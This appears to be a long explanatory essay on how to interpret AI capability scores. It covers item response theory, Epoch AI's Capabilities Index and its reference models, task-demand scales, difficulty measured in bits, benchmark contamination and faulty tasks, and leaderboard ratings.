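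Jo and Wilson compared accuracy and IRT ability on seven open-source models and eight kinds of task. The rankings mostly agreed, but one Qwen model had a higher estimated ability on one kind of task than on another with easier questions, despite having the same accuracy on both. Accuracy is more useful to someone who will give a model many tasks like those in the benchmark, while IRT ability is better for comparing models that attempted different tasks. An anchored report could print both by listing the share of anchor tasks a model passed beside its score.

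### Two models with the same score

A score is least reliable for predicting performance on a particular task when a model's abilities are uneven. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns that remain in benchmark results after accounting for general capability. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variance. The first component gave all benchmarks positive weights and captured about half of the variance. The second separated models that did well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from models that did well at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the agentic end were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was at the opposite end.

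The second component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI filled gaps in the data with estimates from similar results. Still, the Claude pattern fits Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding. Epoch AI considers two explanations for why the first component dominates. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may work separately on many abilities because customers want them all. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the second. If the second is right, a description of models at 150 depends on what developers chose to train, and a model trained differently could reach 150 without fitting the description.

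Correlations between benchmarks are limited evidence that models with the same score pass the same tasks. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that comparing models released years apart inflates such figures, because those models differ on almost any task. An anchor description applies to models with the same score, and general progress over time does little to explain which tasks each of them passes.

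A description based on average success rates may not fit any individual model. Suppose half of the models at 150 pass each coding task 90% of the time and each mathematics task 40% of the time, while the other half do the reverse. Every task then has an average success rate of 65%, so a panel could truthfully write that both kinds of task are typical at 150. But every model would fail tasks of one kind more often than not.

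*The Capability Frontier* (2026) provides related evidence that models complement each other. It argues that testing one model with one output per prompt misses much of the performance that existing models could achieve. In its simulations, choosing among models and outputs improves performance more when tasks are more varied.

Separate scales for different fields would help, as would requiring a task to meet the criterion in every major family of models. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) suggests reporting "generality" alongside ability. A general system solves nearly all tasks up to some difficulty and few beyond it, much like Guttman's ideal pattern. The paper compares an ordinary calculator, which fails only on numbers too long for it, with one that can multiply only even numbers. Readers who saw a low generality value would know that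 the description for a model's score may not fit that model. The best evidence about a particular model is still its own results on the anchor tasks.

### Few models, many of them related

NAEP estimates its curves from large samples of students, whereas AI analysts have perhaps a few hundred models, many of which share training data, methods or a common ancestor. Land and Bikel excluded models whose answers nearly matched another model's, but some remaining pairs had correlations of up to 0.78. They acknowledge that the effective number of independent models is below 114.

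Adding tasks does not fully make up for this. IRT assumes that a model's results on different tasks are related only through its ability. If ten tasks use the same programming library, a model that knows the library will tend to pass all of them, so each task provides less information than the formula implies. *Enough is enough*, an essay on LessWrong, therefore applies a factor that reduces the information credited to real items. Without this correction, the margins of error around a model's score would be too narrow.

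A more serious problem is that the next generation of models may not follow the curves fitted to the last. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods of predicting a full benchmark score from a small part of the benchmark. Across 19 benchmarks, all the methods relied on similarity between models, and their accuracy fell markedly for models stronger than those used to fit them. A new method from the same researchers still did modestly better than the average of a random sample for these stronger models.

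The good results for new agents in the table above do not contradict this. Each new agent combined a language model and a harness that had both appeared elsewhere in the data, and Ge and colleagues state that their method cannot handle entirely new ones. Leaving out a random fifth of models, as in the study of languages, is also an easier test than predicting results for the next generation of models, because the data used for fitting still include close relatives of the missing models.

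A better check would be to fit the curves to models released before a certain date and compare the predictions with the results of later models. Analysts could then report how many tasks still anchor at the same score, as TIMSS does between rounds. Unlike last year's students, an old model can also be tested on this year's new items, as long as it is still available.

### Published examples and training data

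Example tasks help readers understand an anchor description. NAEP can replace the items it releases, but developers may train later models on a public AI task, deliberately or by accident. Those models may then pass the task without having the skill it was meant to test, and the task will move down the item map.

Keeping the tasks secret only partly solves the problem, because training tasks may still closely resemble them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. Some leading evaluation platforms also serve as training platforms. Success on a secret task may therefore reflect a model's skill at a familiar format more than its skill at the wider activity that a panel would describe.

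Agreement with a wrong answer key is better evidence that a model has seen a question before than a correct answer is. Land and Bikel looked at questions whose official answers appeared to be wrong. On tests of preferences, one reward model, a system trained to judge which of two answers is better, agreed with 78% of these official answers, compared with 38% for similar models. This could mean that the test had leaked into its training data, or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel could not examine the training data, so they regard the result as a reason to investigate.

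Test makers can respond by publishing retired examples, keeping the scored tasks private, and regularly writing new tasks of the same kind. If a model does much better on the published tasks than on equally difficult private ones, its scores on the published ones no longer support the description. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes a related check that compares benchmarks to detect suspicious rises in scores after a benchmark's release.

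### Faulty tasks at the top of the map

Tasks that almost every model fails appear at the top of an item map, where readers look for the limits of current AI. Some are there because their answer keys or tests are wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that reject correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*).

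That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, but well over half of the hard ones that OpenAI checked. A panel that used these hard tasks to describe the top of the scale would largely be describing mistakes in the tests. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. If a test accepts only the original programmer's solution, a model that remembers that solution can pass a task that a more capable model fails.

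Mathematics has had similar issues. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and presented a corrected set. For the ECI, Epoch AI could adjust the benchmark's average for faulty problems, but anchoring requires knowing which problems are faulty, because any of them could become an example of what the strongest models can or cannot do.

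The curve of a faulty item often shows signs of the fault. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that a flat curve implies that even some high-ability models failed the item. *AUDITA* (Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues, 2026) found that ambiguous questions about sound recordings appeared difficult but barely distinguished strong respondents from weak ones. In one older dataset, people had to name the animal in a clip that contained both a bird and a dog. NAEP's selection rules would exclude many such items.

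Land and Bikel developed a more specific test. They add an upper limit, d, to the three-parameter model:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For an ordinary item, d is 1, and a sufficiently strong model is almost certain to succeed. If the official answer is wrong, stronger models may agree with it less often than weaker ones. The researchers fit each item with d set to 1 and again with d set to 0, and flag it if the second version fits better. They flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those tested. Of these, 81% had a wrong official answer or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest.

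These percentages rely on a strong AI model's judgement of the answers, because checking some 20,000 questions by hand was impractical. The method also needs many models. Among the 100 most suspicious questions, precision was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. The method can also flag a valid question if weak models guess at random while stronger ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer. Experts should therefore check flagged items before anyone removes them, and should also check any item that every model fails. Land and Bikel had to leave such items out of their fit, because they could not fit a curve to a task that no model passed.

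### Harness, attempts and effort

A model has no single success rate even on a sound task, because the rate depends on how people run the model. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports results for OpenAI's flagship model on a benchmark of interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats all providers alike, and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

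The first score is just below NAEP's 65% criterion, and the second is nearly perfect. A panel could conclude from the first that the model often fails in these environments, and from the second that it almost never does. Each conclusion would be accurate for the conditions tested. The standard harness is better for comparing models, while the other harness shows what a customer with the same software might get.

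Ge and colleagues include the harness in the scale by adding an ability for the language model to an ability for the harness and comparing the sum with the task's difficulty. This predicted held-out results almost as well as giving each combination of model and harness its own ability. But it assumes that a harness adds the same amount whichever model uses it, and they caution that this may stop being true as developers train models together with specialised harnesses.

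The number of attempts also changes what "can do" means. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts. One success may be enough for someone who wants early warning of a dangerous capability, but a company that wants to automate a task without checking every result needs the single-attempt rate.

Effort settings create a further mismatch. The ECI reflects models at their best settings, so combining it with task results from a lower-effort setting would make the tasks look harder than they are for models at that score. Jo and Wilson argue that changes in phrasing, sampling settings and context also shift results systematically, so analysts cannot treat the effects as random noise. They recommend testing several phrasings and publishing an "Evaluation Card" that states what a higher score means and which conditions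 the evaluators fixed or varied. An anchor description for AI could include the same details, for example that models at 150 complete certain repairs in 65% of single attempts with a named harness, at high effort and without internet access.

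## Levels defined by what a task demands

In scale anchoring, researchers describe what a score means after they have the results. They can instead describe each level first, use the descriptions to sort tasks by how demanding they are, and then test how far up the levels an AI model succeeds. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 18 scales and 15 language models. Levels defined this way don't change when new models are added, whereas an existing model's ECI can change with every refit. But what the levels mean depends on how well people have described the demands and judged which tasks make those demands.

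### Eighteen scales of demand

Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The other two cover ways a task can be harder without requiring more ability. "Atypicality" is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in books or online, where a model could have memorised it. "Volume" reflects how long the task takes. Ten simple additions require no more skill than one, but a model that gets each right 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

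Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three example tasks per level. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the examinee has to say where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this task may be level 4 ("High") on the scale for modelling other people's minds but level 0 on the scale for quantitative reasoning.

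To make level 4 equally demanding on every scale, they use a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l − 1) can solve a task at level l. They derived it from the knowledge scales, whose five levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They also give a formal version, in which a task's level l depends on whether at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people would include someone who solves it. The paper assigns the highest such level, but a larger group always has a better chance of including a solver, so it must mean the lowest. If a share p of people can solve the task, the condition is

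1 − (1 − p)^n ≥ 0.95, with n = 10^l

Solving for p gives the range for each level.

| Level | Label | Share of people who can solve the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | At least 95% |
| 1 | Very low | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | Low | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | Intermediate | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | High | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5+ | Very high | Under 0.03% |

By this rule, the Sally–Anne test can't be level 4, because most children pass it by about age five. The rubric apparently ranks it by how much reasoning about other minds it involves, not by how few people can do it. Zhou and colleagues leave a proper calibration against human success rates to future work. Without it, the levels order tasks plausibly within each scale, but a 4 for social reasoning and a 4 for chemistry may not be equally hard.

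### How the researchers rated the tasks

The 16,108 questions came from 20 benchmarks and covered 63 types of task. OpenAI's GPT-4o used step-by-step reasoning to assign each question a level from 0 to 5 on each rubric, which produced 289,944 ratings.

To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale, with three people on each question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two or more levels, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. They measured agreement with an index that compares the variance of the ratings, s², with the variance of random ratings, σ²:

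r = 1 − s²/σ²

Before discussion, the human raters' agreement averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the scales. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. Researchers usually consider agreement above 0.7 good.

These values overstate how closely the raters agreed. With six equally likely levels, σ² is 35/12, or 2.92. If two raters were exactly one level apart on every question, s² would be 0.5 and the index would still be 0.83. An average of 0.86 can therefore include frequent disagreements of one level, which by the rule of thumb is a tenfold difference in how many people can solve the task. The ratings are good enough to describe a large set of questions, but the level of any single question is uncertain. The human raters also co-wrote the paper, so outsiders with only the written rubric might agree less.

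### From ratings to an ability

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers plot its success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling logistic curve. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, shows this for Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, on knowledge of natural sciences. The curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, which is the model's ability score. Because this is an RP50 criterion, the score does not mean that the model can do everything up to level 4.

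A question can be hard for reasons unrelated to science, so the analysis includes a question at level 4 only if none of its other demands is above 4. This left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions. Llama answered 62% of them correctly. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 question would lower Llama's accuracy to below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. Unlike an IRT estimate, its ability also doesn't depend on other models' results.

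The selection removes only part of the interference between scales. A level-4 science question may also require level-4 reasoning, so a model may fail it because of the reasoning rather than the science. Abstraction also has correlations above 0.8 with two other scales.

Estimates at the top of the scale are the least reliable. The battery contains very few good questions at level 5 or above. Some models still get ability estimates above 5, but these come from extending the curve past the data. The researchers stabilize the fit by adding an artificial point with zero success at level 20, which carries half the total weight.

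### Explaining and predicting success

The ratings can explain why a model does well on one benchmark and badly on another that supposedly tests the same thing. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, with abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in abstraction. The model correctly answers 90.5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, where a typical question has demands of only 2, 1 and 0 on these scales. Its accuracy is 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5.

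That last figure is much lower than a reader might expect from abilities above 4. A problem that makes several high demands at once can be far harder than one that makes only one of them, so the abilities have to be considered together. If success required three independent steps and the model had a 50% chance at each, it would succeed 12.5% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether the ratings predict which questions a model will answer correctly. For each model, they trained a classifier on the 18 demand levels and on how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a classifier that used a numerical summary of the question's words and with a Llama model fine-tuned on the full text. The table gives each method's average score over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate models. The scores use the same measure Ge and colleagues used for coding agents, on which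 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test questions | Demand levels | Summary of the words | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar types of task | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new types of task | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The demand levels keep more of their predictive value on unfamiliar material than the other methods do. Their predicted probabilities are off by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar types of task and 4 on new benchmarks. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something real about difficulty. But predictive accuracy fell more for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, than for GPT-4o. Between familiar types of task and new benchmarks, it dropped from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1 and from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to a shortage of very hard questions.

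The test supports the ratings more directly than it supports the published abilities. The classifier learned from thousands of each model's own answers and could combine the demands in any way that improved its predictions. A reader who has only the 18 abilities can't predict a model's results as well by comparing them with a new task's demands.

### Levels assigned by experts

The AI Capability Indicators (2025) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also start from descriptions, but experts judge which level AI has reached. Experts can consider evidence that no benchmark covers, such as how a system behaves in ordinary use. This is useful for fields like robotics, which the text-only scales of Zhou and colleagues leave out. But these judgements don't come with a success rate, so two readers may disagree about how reliably a system at a given level performs.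 Expert judgement is also harder to repeat for every new model than an automated test.

Both approaches need somebody to describe levels beyond what current systems reach. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric, running from 5 to 10+, for tasks that now receive the top rating. By their rule of thumb, only one person in ten million could solve a task at level 8. Nobody could check that figure against human results, and human raters would struggle to recognise such a task. Measuring AI beyond that point requires a definition of difficulty that doesn't depend on what people can do.

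### Difficulty in bits

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), by one of the researchers behind the 18 scales, offers such a definition. In his test, C-test ONE, a model has to continue a sequence such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", which lists Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. A question's difficulty is the effort needed to find the rule by a systematic search.

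To measure this effort, he uses a small language model, which he calls the reference machine. It reads the visible part of the sequence, and the analysis looks for the cheapest hint that lets it produce the right continuation. A hint's cost in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the reference machine gives to its wording, so a likely hint is cheap. The analysis then adds the logarithm of the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that the machine processes with that hint. If c(h) is the cost of hint h and τ(h) is the number of tokens, the difficulty is

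Kt = min over h of [c(h) + log₂ τ(h)]

Suppose the best hint takes 20 bits to specify and the machine then uses 1,024 tokens. The difficulty is 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30 bits. A search that tried hints in order of probability would go through up to about 2²⁰ of them at 1,024 tokens each, or about 2³⁰ tokens in total. Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the search. If the machine can continue the sequence unaided, the hint is empty and the difficulty depends only on the number of tokens.

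Test makers can place a sequence on this scale before any model has solved it, because they start from the rule. For the first battery, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash invented rules and generated sequences from them. The procedure then rejected any sequence that a different rule of similar complexity would continue differently. The letters "a, b, b, c, c" fail this check, since the next letter is c if each letter appears one more time than the letter before it, but d if every letter after a appears twice. Finally, the reference machine had to produce the right continuation when given a hint. Of 151 sequences, 107 were valid, 71 of those had no serious rival rule, and 51 passed the final check with Qwen3-14B as the reference machine.

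Hernández-Orallo gave these 51 sequences to twelve models, from the small OLMo-2-7B to GPT-5.6 Sol, with three attempts each. To succeed, a model had to get all of the next five terms right. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79. For single models it ranged from −0.37 to −0.75, and it was weakest for the two smallest, which solved very few sequences. For the ten models that have an ECI, the rank correlation between ECI and ability in bits was +0.76.

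With 51 sequences, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.65 to −0.88 for the first correlation, so harder sequences in this battery do tend to be harder for AI models. With only ten models, the interval for the second runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, and it would be even wider if it accounted for several of the models coming from the same developers. The two scales probably agree to some extent, but the interval is too wide to tell whether they agree closely.

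The correlations also provide little evidence for the theory. Leaving out the number of tokens changes the correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78. Using only how improbable the visible part of the sequence is under the reference machine gives −0.68. Rank correlations depend only on order and would be the same if the difficulties were squared, so they can't confirm the ratio-scale claim that a sequence of 100 bits is twice as hard as one of 50.

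### What a fixed level depends on

A difficulty in bits depends on the reference machine, but adding new examinees doesn't change it. The paper reports where each model's fitted curve falls to two-thirds and to one-third. A logistic curve is symmetrical, so the 50% point lies midway between those two points.

| Model | Qwen3-14B as reference machine | Phi-4 (14B) | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 bits | 152 bits | 239 bits |
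| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 102 bits | 94 bits | 148 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 bits | 78 bits | 121 bits |

The order of these three models stays the same, but their scores with the weakest machine are 39% to 49% higher than with Qwen3-14B. Some of the difference arises because each machine certified a different set of sequences. A score in bits therefore has to be reported with its reference machine, much as an ECI has to be reported with its fit. Ratings on the 18 scales likewise depend on GPT-4o. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with a small Llama model, average agreement with the human ratings fell from 0.86 to 0.74.

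Fixed levels are most useful at the top of the scale, where the ECI can't place tasks until models start succeeding. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, GPT-5.6 Sol's curve falls below one-third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified sequence is at 380 bits. Test makers can therefore already place tasks that the best model in the study will probably fail, although Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that there are few of them. The order of the hardest ones can be checked only when some model begins to solve them. The tasks are also all sequences, mostly drawing on English-language and Western culture, so a high score may not carry over to repairing software or planning a project.

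The 18 scales are easier to picture than a score in bits. A model with an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences gets about half of the questions somewhat above undergraduate level right. An ability of 160 bits is no easier to picture than an ECI of 150. Taken literally, it refers to a search through 2¹⁶⁰ tokens, far more than any computer could process, so a model that solves a sequence at that level must have found the rule in some other way. A reader would learn more from an item map showing a few sequences at 50, 100 and 150 bits.

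## Anchoring a scale to reference models and human groups

Each ECI score is a position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. This helps readers interpret the score, because many have used those models, while few have any feeling for a difficulty of 160 bits. Most readers know human groups, such as chemists or average adults, even better, but these are harder to place on the scale because people and AI models find different things difficult.

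### How two models fix the numbers

Epoch AI first estimates everything on a raw scale, whose zero and unit come from the benchmarks. The benchmarks' difficulties must add up to zero, and the geometric mean of their slopes must be 1. A linear formula then converts the raw values. If C is a model's raw capability, C₁ is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and C₂ is GPT-5's, then

ECI = 130 + 20(C − C₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

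Substituting C₁ for C gives 130, and substituting C₂ gives 150. Suppose the raw gap between the two reference models is 2.0 and a new model's raw score is 3.7 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The new model's scaled score is 130 + 20 × 3.7/2.0 = 167.

The formula cancels any change that stretches the whole raw scale. If Epoch AI added many benchmarks with steep curves, for example, it would have to shrink all the slopes to keep their mean at 1, and every raw distance might grow by 10%. The gap would then be 2.2 and the new model's distance 4.07, so the model's score would still be 167.

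But a refit can also move one reference model relative to the others. Suppose new results raise GPT-5's estimate, so that its raw gap over Claude 3.5 Sonnet grows to 2.2, while the new model stays 3.7 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new model's score then falls to 163.6. Other models' scores change by different amounts.

| Raw distance above Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ECI if the gap is 2.0 | ECI if the gap is 2.2 | Change |
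|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 120.0 | 120.9 | +0.9 |
| 1.0 | 140.0 | 139.1 | −0.9 |
| 3.7 | 167.0 | 163.6 | −3.4 |
| 4.4 | 174.0 | 170.0 | −4.0 |
| 6.0 | 190.0 | 184.5 | −5.5 |

The error grows with distance from 130. As new models move further from the reference models, their scores depend more on how well Epoch AI has measured the gap between those two older models.

### Why the reference models show no uncertainty

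Epoch AI's statistical method produces several thousand "draws", each a complete set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that is plausible given the benchmark results. Epoch AI applies the formula to each draw separately, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150 in every draw. This convention removes the uncertainty from their two scores, although neither model has been measured perfectly.

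The uncertainty about the reference models appears in the other models' intervals instead. In the example above, suppose we knew the new model's raw distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly, but GPT-5's raw capability could be 0.1 higher or lower. GPT-5's score would still be exactly 150, while the new model's score could be from 165.2 to 168.9.

The order of two models can be much more certain than either score, because an error in the reference gap moves both scores in the same direction. Checking whether their intervals overlap is therefore not enough to compare them. The share of draws in which one model is ahead is a better comparison, since it estimates the probability that the model is more capable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable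 than Claude Fable 5.1. Choosing other reference models would not change these probabilities, because the linear formula preserves the order of the models in each draw.

They do depend on the rest of the statistical model, including some small technical choices. For example, the method cannot use scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI counts a perfect score as 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the choice of limit affects the results.

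The percentage used to represent a perfect score can affect a model's estimated capability. For a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and a typical amount of scatter (σ = 0.1), Epoch AI's formulas give a best-fitting capability about 21 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty if a perfect score counts as 99.9%, but only about 17 points above if it counts as 99%. A model's other results reduce this effect, but they reduce it less if the model has nearly perfect scores on many benchmarks.

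### The latest values

In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported a record ECI of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Lee had earlier put Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The last column of the table gives each model's distance above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a multiple of GPT-5's distance.

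| Model | ECI | Source | Distance, with GPT-5 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | By convention | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | Lee | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Lee | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | Lee | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | Bogaart and colleagues | 1.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | Bogaart and colleagues | 2.2 |

Astra's score rose by 3 points between the two reports, more than the 2 points that separated it from Fable 5.1 in Lee's analysis. New benchmark results may explain part of the rise. Epoch AI also changed its method between the reports, replacing an older way of estimating uncertainty with the draws described above. Bogaart and colleagues write that this change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. Lee's 164 for Fable 5.1 and the November figure of 174 for Fable 5.2 come from different fits, so it would be a mistake to subtract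 one from the other.

Which model leads also depends on the field. In Lee's analysis, Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167.

### "As far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Sonnet"

Astra's ECI of 169 puts it almost as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Someone who used both older models for the same work can remember how much changed between them and expect a change of roughly that size again.

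In the statistical model, both 20-point steps multiply the odds of success on a benchmark by the same factor, which is about 67 for ARC-AGI's slope and 5 for WeirdML's. If GPT-5 scores 50% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the expected scores are 1.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 98.5% for a model at 170. With WeirdML's slope, they are 17% and 83%.

Equal steps on the scale can change a benchmark score by different amounts. If GPT-5 scores 90% on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 raised the score by 26 percentage points, from 64%, but an equal step to a model at 170 would add only 8. A programmer who found that GPT-5 could fix faults that had defeated Claude 3.5 Sonnet can reasonably expect a model at 170 to do better, but can't tell whether it will fix the particular faults that GPT-5 fails to fix.

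A reference model becomes less useful as it ages. After its developer withdraws it, nobody can run it on new benchmarks, so researchers have to estimate its distance from newer models using its old results and models tested on both old and new benchmarks. Readers also forget what it could do, and many people who start using AI later will never have tried it.

Epoch AI could switch to newer reference models by fixing them at their current scores, such as 150 for GPT-5 and 169 for Astra. No score would change on the day of the switch. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet would no longer be fixed at 130, so its score could move in later refits and would have an uncertainty interval. When the index launched, Epoch AI staff said they roughly planned to keep the original pair, although the documentation says these points may be revisited.

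A reference model's name doesn't fully identify it, because the same model performs differently at different effort settings. At launch, Epoch AI assigned 150 to GPT-5 at medium effort. The current index uses each model's best results, so "GPT-5" may now refer to a slightly stronger configuration. In the worked example, if this widened the raw gap from 2.0 to 2.1, the score of the model at 167 would fall to 165.2.

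A model's score can vary widely with its effort setting. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives GPT-6 Astra 57 on its own index at maximum effort, 52 at medium and 43 at low. Someone who knows a model only from its quickest setting may therefore think the reference model is much weaker than it is.

Two indices that use the same reference models can also disagree. Anthropic has adapted the Epoch AI code for an internal index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so scores on this index are not directly comparable with scores on Epoch's. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 on both would make them agree only on those two models, because different benchmarks can still give a third model different scores.

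### How a rating leaderboard fixes its scale

LMArena, a public leaderboard, shows people answers from two anonymous AI models and asks which they prefer. Leaderboards of this kind use a formula like the one for Elo ratings in chess. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, the chance that A wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

As in IRT, the zero is arbitrary, and the operator can set it by fixing one model's rating or the average rating. The number 400 in the formula sets the unit. A should win 64% of the time with a 100-point lead and 91% of the time with a 400-point lead.

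A leaderboard therefore needs only one convention about models, whereas the ECI needs two. An error in the rating of a leaderboard's reference model shifts all the other ratings equally and leaves the gaps between them unchanged, but an error in the ECI's reference gap stretches or shrinks the other gaps too. A rating gap is also easier to interpret, because it translates directly into how often people will prefer one model to the other.

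But the result describes preferences in head-to-head votes, and neither model in a pair needs to have answered correctly. If both fail a hard task, voters may prefer the one whose wrong answer is clearer. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style results such as WebDev Arena out of the ECI because the index's method requires scores between 0 and 1.

### Whether ten points mean the same everywhere

Epoch AI considers a ten-point gain equally impressive anywhere on the ECI scale, so it treats a change in the trend as a change in the speed of progress. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. It estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, appeared in September 2024. For non-reasoning models, it estimates a rate of 6 points a year.

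The 2026 essay on AI's missing y-axis replies that the assumed logistic curve creates these intervals. Suppose three models score 50%, 90% and 98.8% on one benchmark. Their odds of success are 1, 9 and about 81, so the logistic curve spaces them almost evenly. A curve based on the normal distribution, also common in IRT, looks almost the same but makes the second gap only about three-quarters of the first. Benchmark results alone may not show which curve is right.

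The essay treats this as a fairly minor problem. The two curves differ mainly near 0% and 100%, so the choice matters less for a model with mid-range scores on several benchmarks. The essay also reports a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECIs and their rank order, so the chart of progress looks much the same with or without the intervals. But this correlation doesn't show that the intervals are right. If a company released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one, the ranks would climb a hundred places for the same total progress.

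A more serious objection is that the ECI assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and steepness. On any benchmark, going from 50% to 75% must then require exactly the same increase in capability as going from 75% to 90%. A benchmark with only easy and very hard tasks would break this rule, because scores would stall once models had solved the easy tasks. Without the assumption of a common shape, analysts could still rank the models but could no longer say how far apart they are.

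Test makers also design new benchmarks to separate the current generation of models. In the essay's analysis, the slopes of benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times those of earlier ones. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. The faster rise since 2024 may therefore partly reflect a shift in what the index measures.

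The essay describes its evidence for this as far from conclusive. Steeper slopes alone would not produce a false acceleration, because the statistical model estimates and adjusts for each benchmark's slope. The new benchmarks would also have to measure a different mix of skills or have curves of a different shape. WeirdML, a single benchmark, shows no acceleration in 2024, but a group of mathematics benchmarks and the time horizons measured by the research organisation METR both show one. The essay suggests that these two may have the same flaw as the ECI. A better test would be to run old and new models on one fixed set of tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for either group.

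Even if the logistic model holds, whether two equal gains in ECI points are equally impressive depends on the use. Raising a success rate from 50% to 91% multiplies the odds of success about tenfold, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.9%. Only the second gain brings an autopilot anywhere near usable, but the first is worth far more in a system that suggests research ideas a scientist will check anyway.

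### Placing people on the scale

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it had no human score to compare with the models' scores. In September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published an attempt to add nine human groups. The groups were average people, skilled generalists, domain experts, committees of each of these three, top performers, and two groups of high-school students. The Lab collected human results on existing benchmarks and entered each group into the statistical model as if it were another AI model.

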